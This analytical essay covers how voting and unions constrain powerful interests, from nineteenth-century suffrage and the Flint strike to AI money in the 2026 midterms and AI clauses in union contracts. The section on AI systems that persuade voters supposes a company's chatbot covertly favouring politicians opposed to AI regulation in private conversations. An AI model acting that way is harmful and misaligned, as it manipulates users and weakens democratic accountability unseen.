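Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that elites may have extended the vote because they benefited from doing so. Suppose a government has £1,000 to spend and 100 men can vote. A politician can give 51 of them favours worth nearly £20 each, or he can build a sewer worth £15 to everybody. The favours win the election, although they bring the average voter only £10. If 1,000 men can vote, the politician has to spread the favours over 501 of them, at about £2 each, and the sewer wins. The original 100 voters now get £15 each instead of an average of £10, so they may want a wider electorate even if they don't fear a revolt.

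Lizzeri and Persico point to the decline of patronage in nineteenth-century Britain and to its towns' growing spending on water and sewers. But Aidt, Martin Daunton and Jayasri Dutta (2010) found in *The Retrenchment Hypothesis and the Extension of the Franchise in England and Wales* that towns at first spent less on such services when more middle-class taxpayers could vote, and spent more only when poorer people could vote too.

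Both accounts may be true, since some members of Parliament feared the mob and others were tired of paying for patronage. The motive affects how long the vote is likely to last, because an elite that shared power out of fear has a reason to take it back when the fear passes, while one that gained from wider voting does not.

### What did the new voters get?

American states gave women the vote at different times between 1869 and 1920, so Grant Miller could compare states that had just done so with states that had not. In *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008), he found that after women gained the vote, local spending on public health rose by about 35 per cent and child mortality fell by between 8 and 15 per cent. This amounted to about 20,000 fewer child deaths a year nationally, mainly from infectious diseases that campaigns for clean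 water, clean milk and hand-washing could prevent. States that were already changing may have given women the vote sooner, but legislators' voting shifted within a year of each law, and a gradual social trend would probably have taken longer to change it.

Politicians' fear of women voters did not last. In 1921, a year after women won the vote nationwide, Congress passed the Sheppard–Towner Act, which funded health care for mothers and infants. Many members expected women to vote as a group and punish anyone who opposed it. By the end of the decade it was clear that women split between the parties much as men did, and Congress let the funding run out in 1929.

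Elizabeth Cascio and Ebonya Washington studied a later extension of the vote in *Valuing the Vote* (2014). The Voting Rights Act of 1965 suspended the literacy tests that officials in much of the American South had used to keep Black citizens from registering. Cascio and Washington compared counties with large and small Black populations before and after the tests ended, then made the same comparison in southern states that had not used them. Where the tests ended, turnout rose more in counties with larger Black populations, and so did their state funding. State funds rose by roughly 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in turnout. White politicians who now needed Black votes must have provided much of this money, because few Black politicians held state office at the time.

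### How much do voters have to know?

A legislator can guess that mothers want their children to live, and new voters did not have to study the state budget to benefit from it. But voters can punish an official for stealing only if they know about the theft. Brazil's government created an unusually good test of this in 2003, when it began to choose towns by public lottery and audit how they had spent federal money. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared towns audited before the 2004 election with towns audited afterwards. Mayors in the two groups were about equally corrupt, but only voters in the first group had seen the results before the election.

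Where auditors found two instances of corruption, publishing them before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, a 17 per cent reduction. The effect was larger in towns with a local radio station, which could report the findings. Honest mayors in those towns did better when the audit was published before the election. Still, mayors publicly found to be corrupt kept most of their chance of re-election. If corruption lost votes only through publication, the gap between an honest and a corrupt mayor's chances of re-election (g − b) would be 0.07, and a mayor would stay honest only if he valued another term at more than fourteen times what he could steal.

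Other attempts to inform voters have been less effective. Thad Dunning and colleagues (2019) coordinated field experiments in several countries, including Benin, Mexico and Uganda, in which researchers gave voters information about their politicians shortly before an election. On average, the information did not change how people voted. Voters may take a researcher's leaflet less seriously than an official audit that everyone in town has heard about on the radio. When voters all know the same thing, they can also expect one another to act on it.

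The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels have broader doubts about voters' judgement. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), they argue that most people vote according to their social group and party, and often adopt the party's opinions afterwards. Those who do judge the government's record tend to look only at the economy in the last few months before the election. They may also punish politicians for things no politician controls. In the book's most famous example, Woodrow Wilson lost votes in New Jersey's beach towns and counties in 1916, after sharks killed four people there that summer.

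The shark result may be an accident of the data. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall, the same Hall who criticised Anthropic's constitution, found little evidence that shark attacks across American history affected presidential elections. The evidence for party loyalty is much stronger, but it does not contradict the studies of suffrage, because politicians gave new voters what they visibly needed whether or not those voters knew much about public policy. Voters do much worse when the cause of a harm is uncertain. A clerk who loses her job in 2026 may not know whether to blame an AI system, a tariff or her manager, and whom she should vote against depends on which of them was responsible.

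### The AI money in the 2026 midterms

Americans voted on 3 November 2026 for every seat in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many governorships. Two networks of super PACs tried to influence what the winners would do about AI. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Its largest donors included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated non-profit, on condition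 that none of the money went towards elections.

Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won, NDTV Profit reported. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled at the time. These success rates, 59 and 85 per cent, mainly reflect which races each group chose. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won without its help. Molly White, a writer who tracks the technology industry's political spending, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. It earns the donor some goodwill and makes it look powerful.

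Candidates backed by this money did worse in competitive races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve such races that had been decided by the morning after the election, and the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency money lost nine. Most of that money came from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race alone. But Leading the Future's allies also failed in their largest bet of the general election, more than $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

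In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and found that advertising, letters and visits from campaigners had, on average, almost no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters already knew which party they preferred. Money is more likely to change votes in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party and few voters know much about them. The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, by Sledge's count, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending by late October had gone to contested general-election races.

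They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI developers to be more open about safety. He ran in the June primary for a Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, 35 per cent to 39 with most votes counted, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

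The attacks may have had little effect on the result. The retiring congressman and the state's governor both endorsed Lasher, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent at least $10 million supporting him. Some observers thought the attacks had only made Bores better known. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he promised not to take orders from either of the two big AI companies interested in the race.

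Leading the Future could still have gained if other legislators became afraid. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, had tried the same method in 2024, when it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost, and other politicians noticed. Fear of losing an election normally makes legislators answer to voters, but a donor who can credibly threaten to end their careers can use the same fear. Donors need further examples of such defeats to keep the threat credible. In 2026 Brown ran again and won despite the $64 million spent against him, and White expects lawmakers to be less afraid of Fairshake as a result.

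Leading the Future also lost some of its own support over the Bores race. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI employees, NDTV Profit reported, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. The network also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then supported state AI laws that its funders opposed. Donors have much the same problem as Acemoglu and Robinson's poor majority, because a candidate who makes a promise before an election may have no reason to keep it afterwards.

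### Did voters punish the AI industry?

Voters gave their clearest answer about AI in local ballot measures on data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems run. Many were angry about the buildings because they expected higher electricity bills, heavy water use and few local jobs. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 measures. Voters approved 27 that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes.

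A local ballot measure covers a single issue, so party loyalty and dislike of the president affect the vote less. But the towns that voted on these measures were not a random sample, because people usually get a measure onto the ballot where they are already angry and organised.

The evidence on candidates is much less clear. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. Two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. But in an October NBC News poll, only 3 per cent had named AI data centres as the country's most important issue, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI ranked last among the reasons people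 gave for their vote, at 1 per cent.

The answers differ because the polls asked different questions. A voter asked to rate data centres can call them a major factor and say the same about every other issue. In exit polls by CBS News (2026), about nine in ten voters called the cost of living a major factor, and about as many said the same of corruption. A voter who has to pick one issue will probably pick something larger. NBC's exit poll also asked for the country's most important issue, but it offered only six choices, and AI was not among them. Adevărul's *Doi din trei americani dezaprobă activitatea lui Trump* (2026) reports that 39 per cent chose the economy and 33 per cent the state of democracy. Voters may also have counted data centres as part of the cost of living, since many people blamed them for their electricity bills.

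In the 2026 midterms, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress, including Senate seats in Texas, South Carolina and Iowa. Some commentators credited anger at data centres. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on their attitude to AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "boosters". That figure means little unless we know what share of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters. In Newsweek's ratings, party also predicted a member's view of data centres, so any swing against Republicans would have removed many of the industry's supporters.

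The country moved towards the Democrats for many reasons besides AI, so nobody can tell from the results whether AI affected these races. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and the usual midterm losses of a president's party, although he thinks data centres mattered too. In a survey of about 80,000 voters, around four in ten said they were voting to express opposition to President Trump, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

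Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports survey research in which people who opposed a local data centre were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even among people with the same party and ideology. This is better evidence that the issue changed votes than counting how many politicians who supported data centres lost, but the influence could run either way. Achen and Bartels would expect people who had already decided to vote Democratic to adopt the party's view of data centres. Politicians also have little to fear from opposition that doesn't change votes, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans.

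Politicians still acted as if they were afraid. A memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck", referring to Jon Husted, the Ohio senator whom Brown defeated. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn’t the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) quotes the memo's warning that politicians "will not go near the next one" if data centres were blamed for his defeat. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025, but before the election he promised to stop issuing permits for new data centres.

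Public Citizen, a consumer group, then found that Texas was still issuing some permits, and the state had to shut down an automatic system that granted them. Voters removed Abbott anyway. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, had told them that his pause was a pause in name only and promised a real moratorium. Abbott's change of mind is better evidence that he feared the voters than his defeat is that they punished him over the permits, because it came before the vote and concerned this issue alone. It also suggests that a frightened politician may do only enough to look as if he has changed.

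### From votes to laws

The election has so far produced no federal law on AI. A bill needs a majority in the House, usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Trump, who has praised data centres, can still veto a bill, and Congress can override him only with two-thirds of both chambers. Madison's vetoes restrain officials, but they also help a private company stop a new rule that the public wants, because the company needs to persuade only one of those who can block it.

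A new majority can hold hearings and force companies to hand over documents without passing a new law. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Democrats were promising plenty of subpoenas. These would help with the lack of information that weakens most checks on AI companies. Governors and state legislatures can also act sooner than Congress, as long as Congress doesn't override them.

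Elections can restrain AI companies only through governments. Voters cannot dismiss the head of OpenAI or Anthropic, and a person in Kenya or Brazil who uses an American model cannot vote for the Congress that might regulate it. Those users are in a similar position to a Manchester mill worker in 1830, who lived under the laws of a Parliament he had no part in choosing.

### AI systems that persuade voters

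Campaign advertising seldom changes minds in a general election, but conversation with an AI system may work better. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford found that the AI systems they tested were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is especially useful because many persuasion studies measure only what people say they think.

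In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, a larger gain than came from tailoring arguments to each person. The most persuasive models filled their answers with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

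In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues*, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points. Lasher beat Bores by four points, so that race would have been tied if two in every hundred voters had switched from Lasher to Bores.

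The participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, and it is uncertain whether a campaign could get similar results from the public. Most people would close the window if a campaign's chatbot started a conversation about a congressional primary. Voters will also hear from the other side, which can use the same technology, and a measured change of opinion may fade before election day.

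Many people already ask chatbots about the news, so an AI company would not have to start the conversation. If its chatbot slightly favoured politicians who opposed AI regulation, it could protect them from voters' anger and weaken the fear of voters that makes elections work. Opponents can see and answer a television advertisement, but they could not see millions of private conversations, each a little different. The voters in those conversations could not easily discover that the answers favoured one side.

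## Why could unions make large employers bargain, and can they still?

Voters may have to wait years to remove a politician, but workers can stop work on any day, and their employer starts losing money at once. A worker who stops alone, however, will probably lose her job and change nothing. Unions grew powerful when workers found ways to stop together, which required governments that would let them. Both mattered in the winter of 1936–37, when strikers in Flint, Michigan, halted General Motors (GM), then the largest manufacturer in the world.

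### How the Flint strike stopped General Motors

GM employed about 47,000 people in Flint. When the organiser Wyndham Mortimer arrived there in June 1936, he found only 122 paid-up members of the United Automobile Workers (UAW), a union barely a year old, and suspected that many were company spies. A Senate committee later found that GM had spent almost $1 million on detective agencies in two and a half years. Workers who could not tell which colleagues were informers had little reason to expect others to join a strike.

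Mortimer and his colleague Robert Travis therefore looked for a place where a few strikers could stop much of GM's production. GM stamped steel into car bodies with dies, heavy metal forms that were made for each new model and took months to replace. Most of the dies for the 1937 cars were in two Fisher plants, Fisher Body No. 1 in Flint and one in Cleveland. The organisers estimated that about three-quarters of GM's production depended on these two plants.

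The union planned to strike in January, after Frank Murphy, a Democrat friendly to unions, became governor of Michigan. But workers in Cleveland stopped work on 28 December, and two days later workers in Flint saw GM loading dies onto railway wagons, apparently to move them to plants where the union was weaker. That evening they occupied Fisher Body No. 1. Another group had already occupied the smaller Fisher Body No. 2. By staying inside instead of picketing outside, the strikers kept GM from moving the dies or bringing in other people to use them. The police could not remove the strikers without a fight among the company's machines.

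GM went to court, and Judge Edward Black ordered the strikers out. The union then discovered that Black owned more than $200,000 of GM shares, and nobody enforced his order. On 11 January the company turned off the heating in Fisher Body No. 2, and its guards stopped supporters from bringing in food. Police attacked with tear gas and later with guns, wounding fourteen strikers. The strikers drove them back with fire hoses, bottles and car-door hinges.

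Murphy sent in the National Guard to keep the two sides apart, but he would not use it to clear the plants. On 1 February the union drew the company's guards to one Chevrolet plant by staging a disturbance there, then seized another that made all of Chevrolet's engines. A second judge ordered the strikers to leave, but Murphy again would not use the Guard to remove them, and he pressed both sides to negotiate. GM's production fell from about 50,000 cars a week in December to about 150 cars in the first ten days of February.

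GM signed an agreement on 11 February, 44 days into the strike. It recognised the UAW as the bargaining agent for the union's own members, promised not to punish strikers and agreed to begin talks. In a separate letter to Murphy, it promised not to bargain with any rival group in the seventeen plants that had gone on strike for six months without his permission. These terms were modest, since the union had wanted to represent all GM workers. But workers elsewhere now knew that GM could lose, and the UAW had several hundred thousand members by the end of the year. Three weeks after the Flint agreement, US Steel recognised a union without a strike.

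The strikers had leverage and coordination, but they were trespassing, and a different governor could have had them removed. Earlier governors had often used troops to break strikes. Murphy feared a massacre and had won office with workers' votes. He lost the next election, in 1938, after opponents attacked him for tolerating the sit-downs. In 1939 the Supreme Court ruled that employers could dismiss workers who occupied a plant, which largely ended the tactic.

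### Why a few workers can sometimes stop everyone

The die plants were a chokepoint, a place in a production chain where a few people can halt the whole. A strike there also costs the union less. In 2023 the UAW had about 146,000 members at the three big Detroit carmakers, a strike fund of $825 million and strike pay of $500 a week. If everyone had walked out, the fund would have paid

146,000 × $500 = $73 million a week

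and run dry in about eleven weeks. The union instead began with roughly 13,000 workers at three plants, at a cost of $6.5 million a week, and threatened to add more. At that rate the fund could have lasted more than two years. The carmakers did not know which plant would be next, and after six weeks they agreed to raise wages by 25 per cent over the life of the contract.

Timothy Mitchell, a political theorist, gives chokepoints a much larger role in *Carbon Democracy* (2011). He argues that coal helped workers win votes, pensions and shorter hours in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Industrial countries burned coal for almost everything, and it travelled from a few mining districts along a few railway lines and through a few ports. Miners worked in small groups far underground, where managers could hardly supervise them, and could agree to stop work. If railwaymen and dockers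 joined them, they could bring a country to a halt. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries.

Oil was harder for strikers to stop. It rose to the surface under its own pressure or was pumped, so it needed fewer workers, and they worked above ground where managers could watch them. Pipelines replaced many railwaymen. Buyers could avoid a strike in one port by redirecting tankers to another, even when the ships were already at sea. Mitchell argues that American officials encouraged Europe's move to oil after 1945 partly to weaken the miners' unions.

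His account explains where workers had power better than it explains democracy. Denmark had almost no coal but developed strong unions and widespread voting rights early. Oil workers have also used chokepoints. In Iran, their 1978 strike cut off most of the Shah's oil exports and helped bring him down.

Employers and governments can prepare for a strike at a chokepoint. British miners had defeated the government in 1972 and 1974, so Margaret Thatcher's government piled up coal at power stations before the next big strike, which began in March 1984. The stations also burned more oil, and most miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The strikers went back a year later, having won nothing. In 1980 the Italian carmaker Fiat ordered tens of thousands of layoffs, and the strike that followed collapsed after about a month. *Labor Unions Can Counterbalance the Big Tech Oligarchy* (Burns, 2025) describes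 how managers offered better terms to workers who left voluntarily, which divided a union movement that had looked formidable. White-collar staff also marched against the strike.

### How the law decided whether workers could combine

For a long time the law treated coordination among workers as a crime. Under Britain's Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800, workers could go to prison for agreeing to seek higher wages or shorter hours. Parliament repealed the acts in 1824 after a campaign led by Francis Place, a London tailor who believed that workers organized mainly because the law forbade it and would lose interest once it was legal. Instead, a wave of strikes followed. A new act in 1825 let workers bargain over pay and hours but punished them for "molesting" or "obstructing" anyone, words that judges could apply to many ordinary strikes.

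American judges also stopped strikes, sometimes under the antitrust laws. But the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, or Wagner Act, forbade private employers to dismiss workers for joining a union, and set up a board to hold workplace elections. If most workers voted for a union, the employer had to bargain with it in good faith, though it did not have to agree to anything. Many companies, including GM, ignored the act because they expected the Supreme Court to strike it down. The court upheld it in April 1937, two months after the Flint agreement.

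The share of American workers in unions rose from about 11 per cent in 1934 to nearly 35 per cent in 1945, according to *Will the Blue Tsunami Bring a New Deal for Unions?*, a union activist's article in Common Dreams. Wartime demand for labour also helped unions grow. Federal officials wanted no stoppages in arms factories, so they supported unions in return for promises not to strike.

In 1947 Congress passed the Taft–Hartley Act over President Truman's veto. It let states ban contracts that require every worker to pay towards the union, so workers in those states can get the benefits of a union contract without paying for it. It also outlawed most secondary strikes, in which workers strike at one company to put pressure on another that it does business with. A union in dispute with a carmaker could no longer ask steelworkers to strike at the mills that supplied the carmaker. The ban took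 away many of the chokepoints Mitchell describes, because the workers best placed to stop a company often work for a different company.

### The strike that failed

In August 1981, President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers, who had seemed to have as much leverage as any workers. Airliners could not fly safely without them, and a new controller needed years of training. About 13,000 had walked out on 3 August, demanding higher pay and a 32-hour week. Federal law forbade strikes by government employees, and Reagan had given them 48 hours to return.

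The government had been preparing for months. It limited flights at busy airports and staffed the control towers with supervisors, military controllers and union members who had refused to strike. Within about a week, airlines were flying roughly three-quarters of their normal schedule. Airline pilots kept flying, and polls showed that most Americans supported the president. In October the government took away the union's right to represent controllers.

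The controllers were more skilled than most of the Flint strikers, but the government could manage without them while it replaced them. Rebuilding a full staff took years and cost a great deal, and Reagan was willing to pay. The controllers' employer could also enforce the law itself, whereas GM had to ask a governor, who refused.

Private employers had been free to hire permanent replacements for most strikers since a Supreme Court ruling in 1938, but few large ones dared to until after 1981, when more began to do so. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 187 strikes and lockouts involving at least 1,000 workers in 1980, but only 54 in 1985. The deep recession of the early 1980s and competition from imports must explain some of the fall, because workers who fear their plant will close are also less likely to strike.

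### What unions did for wages and inequality

Inequality in the United States fell as unions grew and rose as they shrank, but the fall and the rise could both have had other causes. Reliable surveys of union membership began only in 1973, so for decades researchers could say little about the years when unions grew fastest. *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century* (2021), by Henry Farber, Daniel Herbst, Ilyana Kuziemko and Suresh Naidu, filled much of this gap with opinion polls, mostly by Gallup. Since 1936, these polls had asked nearly a million people whether anyone in their household belonged to a union.

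Union households earned about 11 to 22 per cent more (10 to 20 log points) than similar households without a union member. This advantage changed little over eighty years, although the makeup of union membership shifted. When unions were strongest, in the mid-twentieth century, union households were less educated and less white than others, so the gain went to families that would otherwise have been poorer.

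To separate the effect of unions from other changes between the mid-1930s and the late 1940s, Farber and colleagues compared states. Two government decisions, the Wagner Act and wartime support for unions in defence industries, helped unions much more in some states than in others. Inequality fell further in states where these decisions added more union members. The researchers conclude that unions explain a significant share of the large fall in inequality over the period.

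John DiNardo and David Lee reached a result much less favourable to unions in *Economic Impacts of New Unionization on Private Sector Employers* (2004). They compared workplaces where a union narrowly won an election between 1984 and 1999 with workplaces where a union narrowly lost. A union that gets 51 per cent of the vote and one that gets 49 probably face similar employers and workers, so any later difference in wages should come from the union. They found almost no difference in wages and little effect on whether the business survived.

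Both results can be right. When a union wins an election with 51 per cent of the vote, both the union and the employer know that nearly half the voters opposed it. Suppose a full strike would cost the employer $10 million and the raise the union demands would cost $4 million. By the rule for concessions, the employer gives way only if it puts the chance of an effective strike above 40 per cent. It may put that chance well below 40 per cent for a narrowly elected union and well above it for one with 90 per cent support.

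*Long-Run Impacts of Unions on Firms* (2012), by Lee and Alexandre Mas, supports this explanation. Between 1961 and 1999, a union election victory reduced a company's stock market value by about $40,500 on average for each worker the union covered, which suggests that investors expected the union to win a good deal of money. The loss was close to zero after narrow victories and grew with the union's share of the vote.

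The period also matters, because DiNardo and Lee studied elections held after 1981, when employers feared strikes less. Kate Bronfenbrenner's *No Holds Barred* (2009) found that about half of new unions still had no contract a year after winning their elections, and that employers dismissed workers during a third of election campaigns. An employer that illegally dismisses a worker usually owes only lost wages, minus whatever the worker has earned elsewhere, so it may consider dismissal a cheap way to frighten the others.

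Studies of single workplaces also leave out what strong unions do for workers who never join. In the 1950s many employers matched union wages to keep unions out. Bruce Western and Jake Rosenfeld tried to include this effect in *Unions, Norms, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2011). They attributed about a third of the growth in wage inequality among men since 1973, and a fifth among women, to the decline of unions. These estimates are less certain than the others, because areas where unions collapsed often lost their factories at the same time.

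Union members made up 20.1 per cent of employees in 1983, when the current official series began, and about 10 per cent in 2025. In private companies the share is closer to 6 per cent. Union contracts cover slightly more people than belong to unions, and Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) puts the total at 16.5 million, or 11.2 per cent. The rate is 4.4 per cent in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance, where AI systems can already help with much of the work.

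### What workers have won on AI

Unions have begun to bargain over AI. In 2023 Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days and won a contract that bars studios from making them use AI. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has between 85 and 90 contracts that mention AI, its president told Axios. At ZeniMax, a video game company that Microsoft owns, managers must notify the union and negotiate before they introduce new AI tools. The strictest clause may be one transport workers in Columbus, Ohio, won in 2024. It gives them a veto over driverless vehicles in the local transit authority's services, according to the Greek news site Newmoney.gr.

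In October 2026, city workers in Oakland, California, threatened to strike, partly over AI. Their contract, summarised in IFPTE Local 21's *What We Won* (2025), had expired on 30 June. Newmoney.gr reports that they feared AI tools would lead to closer monitoring and wrong assessments of their work. They wanted a promise that nobody would lose a job or face discipline because of AI. They also wanted advance notice of new systems, information about how the systems worked and the right to bargain over their use.

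Members of a major Oakland city workers' union voted by more than 94 per cent to authorise a strike during contract talks (Russell, 2026, *Major Oakland union votes to authorize strike amid contentious contract talks*). The union then called a one-day stoppage for 5 November, which more than 1,000 workers could have joined (Russell, 2026, *More than 1,000 Oakland city workers could strike Nov. 5*). Within days the city offered a three-year deal and the union put off the strike. Newmoney.gr reports that the deal requires the city to retrain workers whose jobs are at risk from automation, or move them to other duties, instead of dismissing them.

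The timing suggests that the strike threat worked. Oakland settled with its two largest civilian unions only after they had authorised strikes (Yassin, 2026, *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/1/2026*). The city's first offer had reportedly included no cost-of-living raises, and the final one included 9 per cent over three years. But Oakland's firefighters, whom California law forbids to strike, had just won 16 per cent over five years, a slightly higher yearly rate. Still, the civilian unions also defeated a demand that workers pay more towards their pensions and health care.

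Oakland may have given up little by promising not to dismiss staff because of AI, since it may have had no plans to replace them with AI in the next three years. The promise will matter if the city later decides to replace staff, but the union may have trouble proving that AI was the reason, because a city short of money can say that it cut the post to balance the budget. Workers would need records of what the software does and who used to do that work, so the demand for information may matter as much as the promise about jobs.

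In nearby San José, the union IFPTE Local 21 asked in *Proposal #16* (2026) that AI never be the only basis for hiring, promotion or discipline, and that employees be able to challenge such decisions through the contract's grievance procedure. Two weeks later, the city responded in its *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026) by pointing to its existing AI policy, which already prohibits some fully automated decisions. The substance was similar, but a city that wants to keep its freedom may prefer a policy, because an employer can normally rewrite its own policy but needs the union's agreement to change a signed contract. Members later voted by 97 per cent to authorise a strike (IFPTE Local 21, *Thousands of San Jose City Workers Announce Strike Vote Results*, 2026), and the two sides then reached a tentative agreement, according to KQED's *San José Averts Strike With Tentative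 Labor Deal*.

Unions still have to enforce a clause after an employer signs it. Politico's journalists took their managers to arbitration over inaccurate AI tools that the newsroom had introduced without the union's permission, and management withdrew the tools. Unions at Yale say the university introduced an AI tool called Clarity without the 90 days' notice their agreement requires. Yale had invested $150 million in it, according to Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI*. An employer will be harder to persuade to drop a system after spending that much on it. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* argues that unions must bargain over the design of AI systems, because notice shortly before installation comes too late to change much. Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards*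 reports that arbitrators refused hospital staff even this notice.

These protections may also burden people who have no say in the negotiations. Bloomberg Government's *New California AI Bills Put Labor Union Notice Duties in Focus* accuses public-sector unions of using distrust of AI to protect their members' work. Its example is software that halved a Los Angeles County resident's wait for a permit to rebuild after the 2025 fires. But involving workers need not make a system less useful. Social Europe cites an experiment by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

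### Bargaining with a whole industry

Clauses like these cover only the minority of American workers who have a union. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026 in a series with the AFL-CIO union federation's Tech Institute, argues that workers need what Galbraith called "countervailing power" as employers adopt AI. It recommends that Congress pass the PRO Act, which the House passed in 2020 and 2021 but the Senate did not. Those versions would have fined employers for illegal dismissals, stopped them from permanently replacing strikers, made secondary strikes legal again, and provided for arbitration when a new union and an employer could not agree on a first contract.

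These changes address several weaknesses that appeared after 1947, but they would still leave most unions bargaining with one employer at a time. A company that has promised not to replace its staff with AI may lose business to a competitor that hasn't. And as Galbraith noted, a company in a competitive industry may have no monopoly profits to share.

In the Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published on 12 November, Patrick Oakford proposes addressing this problem through sectoral bargaining. A union negotiates one set of terms for many employers in the same industry, so that none can undercut the others by ignoring those terms. Federal labour law generally prevents states from writing their own rules for bargaining in private companies, and Oakford wants Congress to let them do so for bargaining with groups of employers over AI. He also examines industry standard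 boards, on which representatives of workers and employers help to set minimum standards. California has had one for fast food since 2023, and the state law that created it raised the minimum pay of most fast-food workers to $20 an hour.

A standards board could protect people who have never joined a union. But it gives workers a seat without the power to press employers by withholding their work, so its decisions depend on whoever appoints the other members. Sectoral bargaining is hard when a union represents only 4 per cent of an industry's workers, because it cannot easily threaten every employer in the industry with a strike. Hollywood's writers could threaten all the studios because their union already covered the whole trade and the studios already bargained together.

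Either reform needs a law from Congress, which President Trump could veto. Even the union activist writing in Common Dreams does not expect complete victory in the next two years. States can regulate employers directly. Newmoney.gr reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that bars employers from firing or disciplining workers solely on an automated system's decision, and another that limits AI surveillance at work. Unions lobbied for both laws, which will help many people who have no union.

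### Could AI companies' own staff stop them?

These contracts restrain employers that use AI, but not the frontier developers, which train the most capable general models. Those developers' own employees are best placed to withhold something from them. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about a proposal for developers to deliberately slow their work on more capable models.

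A signed letter can help employees coordinate. An employee who worries about the pace of development may think she is almost alone until she sees a thousand names, and each signature gives managers more evidence that their staff are uneasy. But everyone who signed could go back to work the next morning, and the company would lose nothing that day. Managers also have to guess how many of the signatories would strike. In a strike, workers make a specific demand and stop work on a set date, and the losses grow until one side gives way.

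On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all, unless he returned. Altman was back within five days. The threat was credible because nearly everyone had made it and they all had somewhere to go. But it also defeated a check on the company, since the board's job was to supervise Altman, which shows that employees who can stop a company may not use that power to slow it down.

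They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares when the board dismissed Altman. Staff at other developers have similar interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Giving Workers More Power to Bargain Over AI* (2026). Whereas an engineer who struck in Flint risked his wages, an AI researcher who helps slow her company may reduce the value of shares worth many times her salary.

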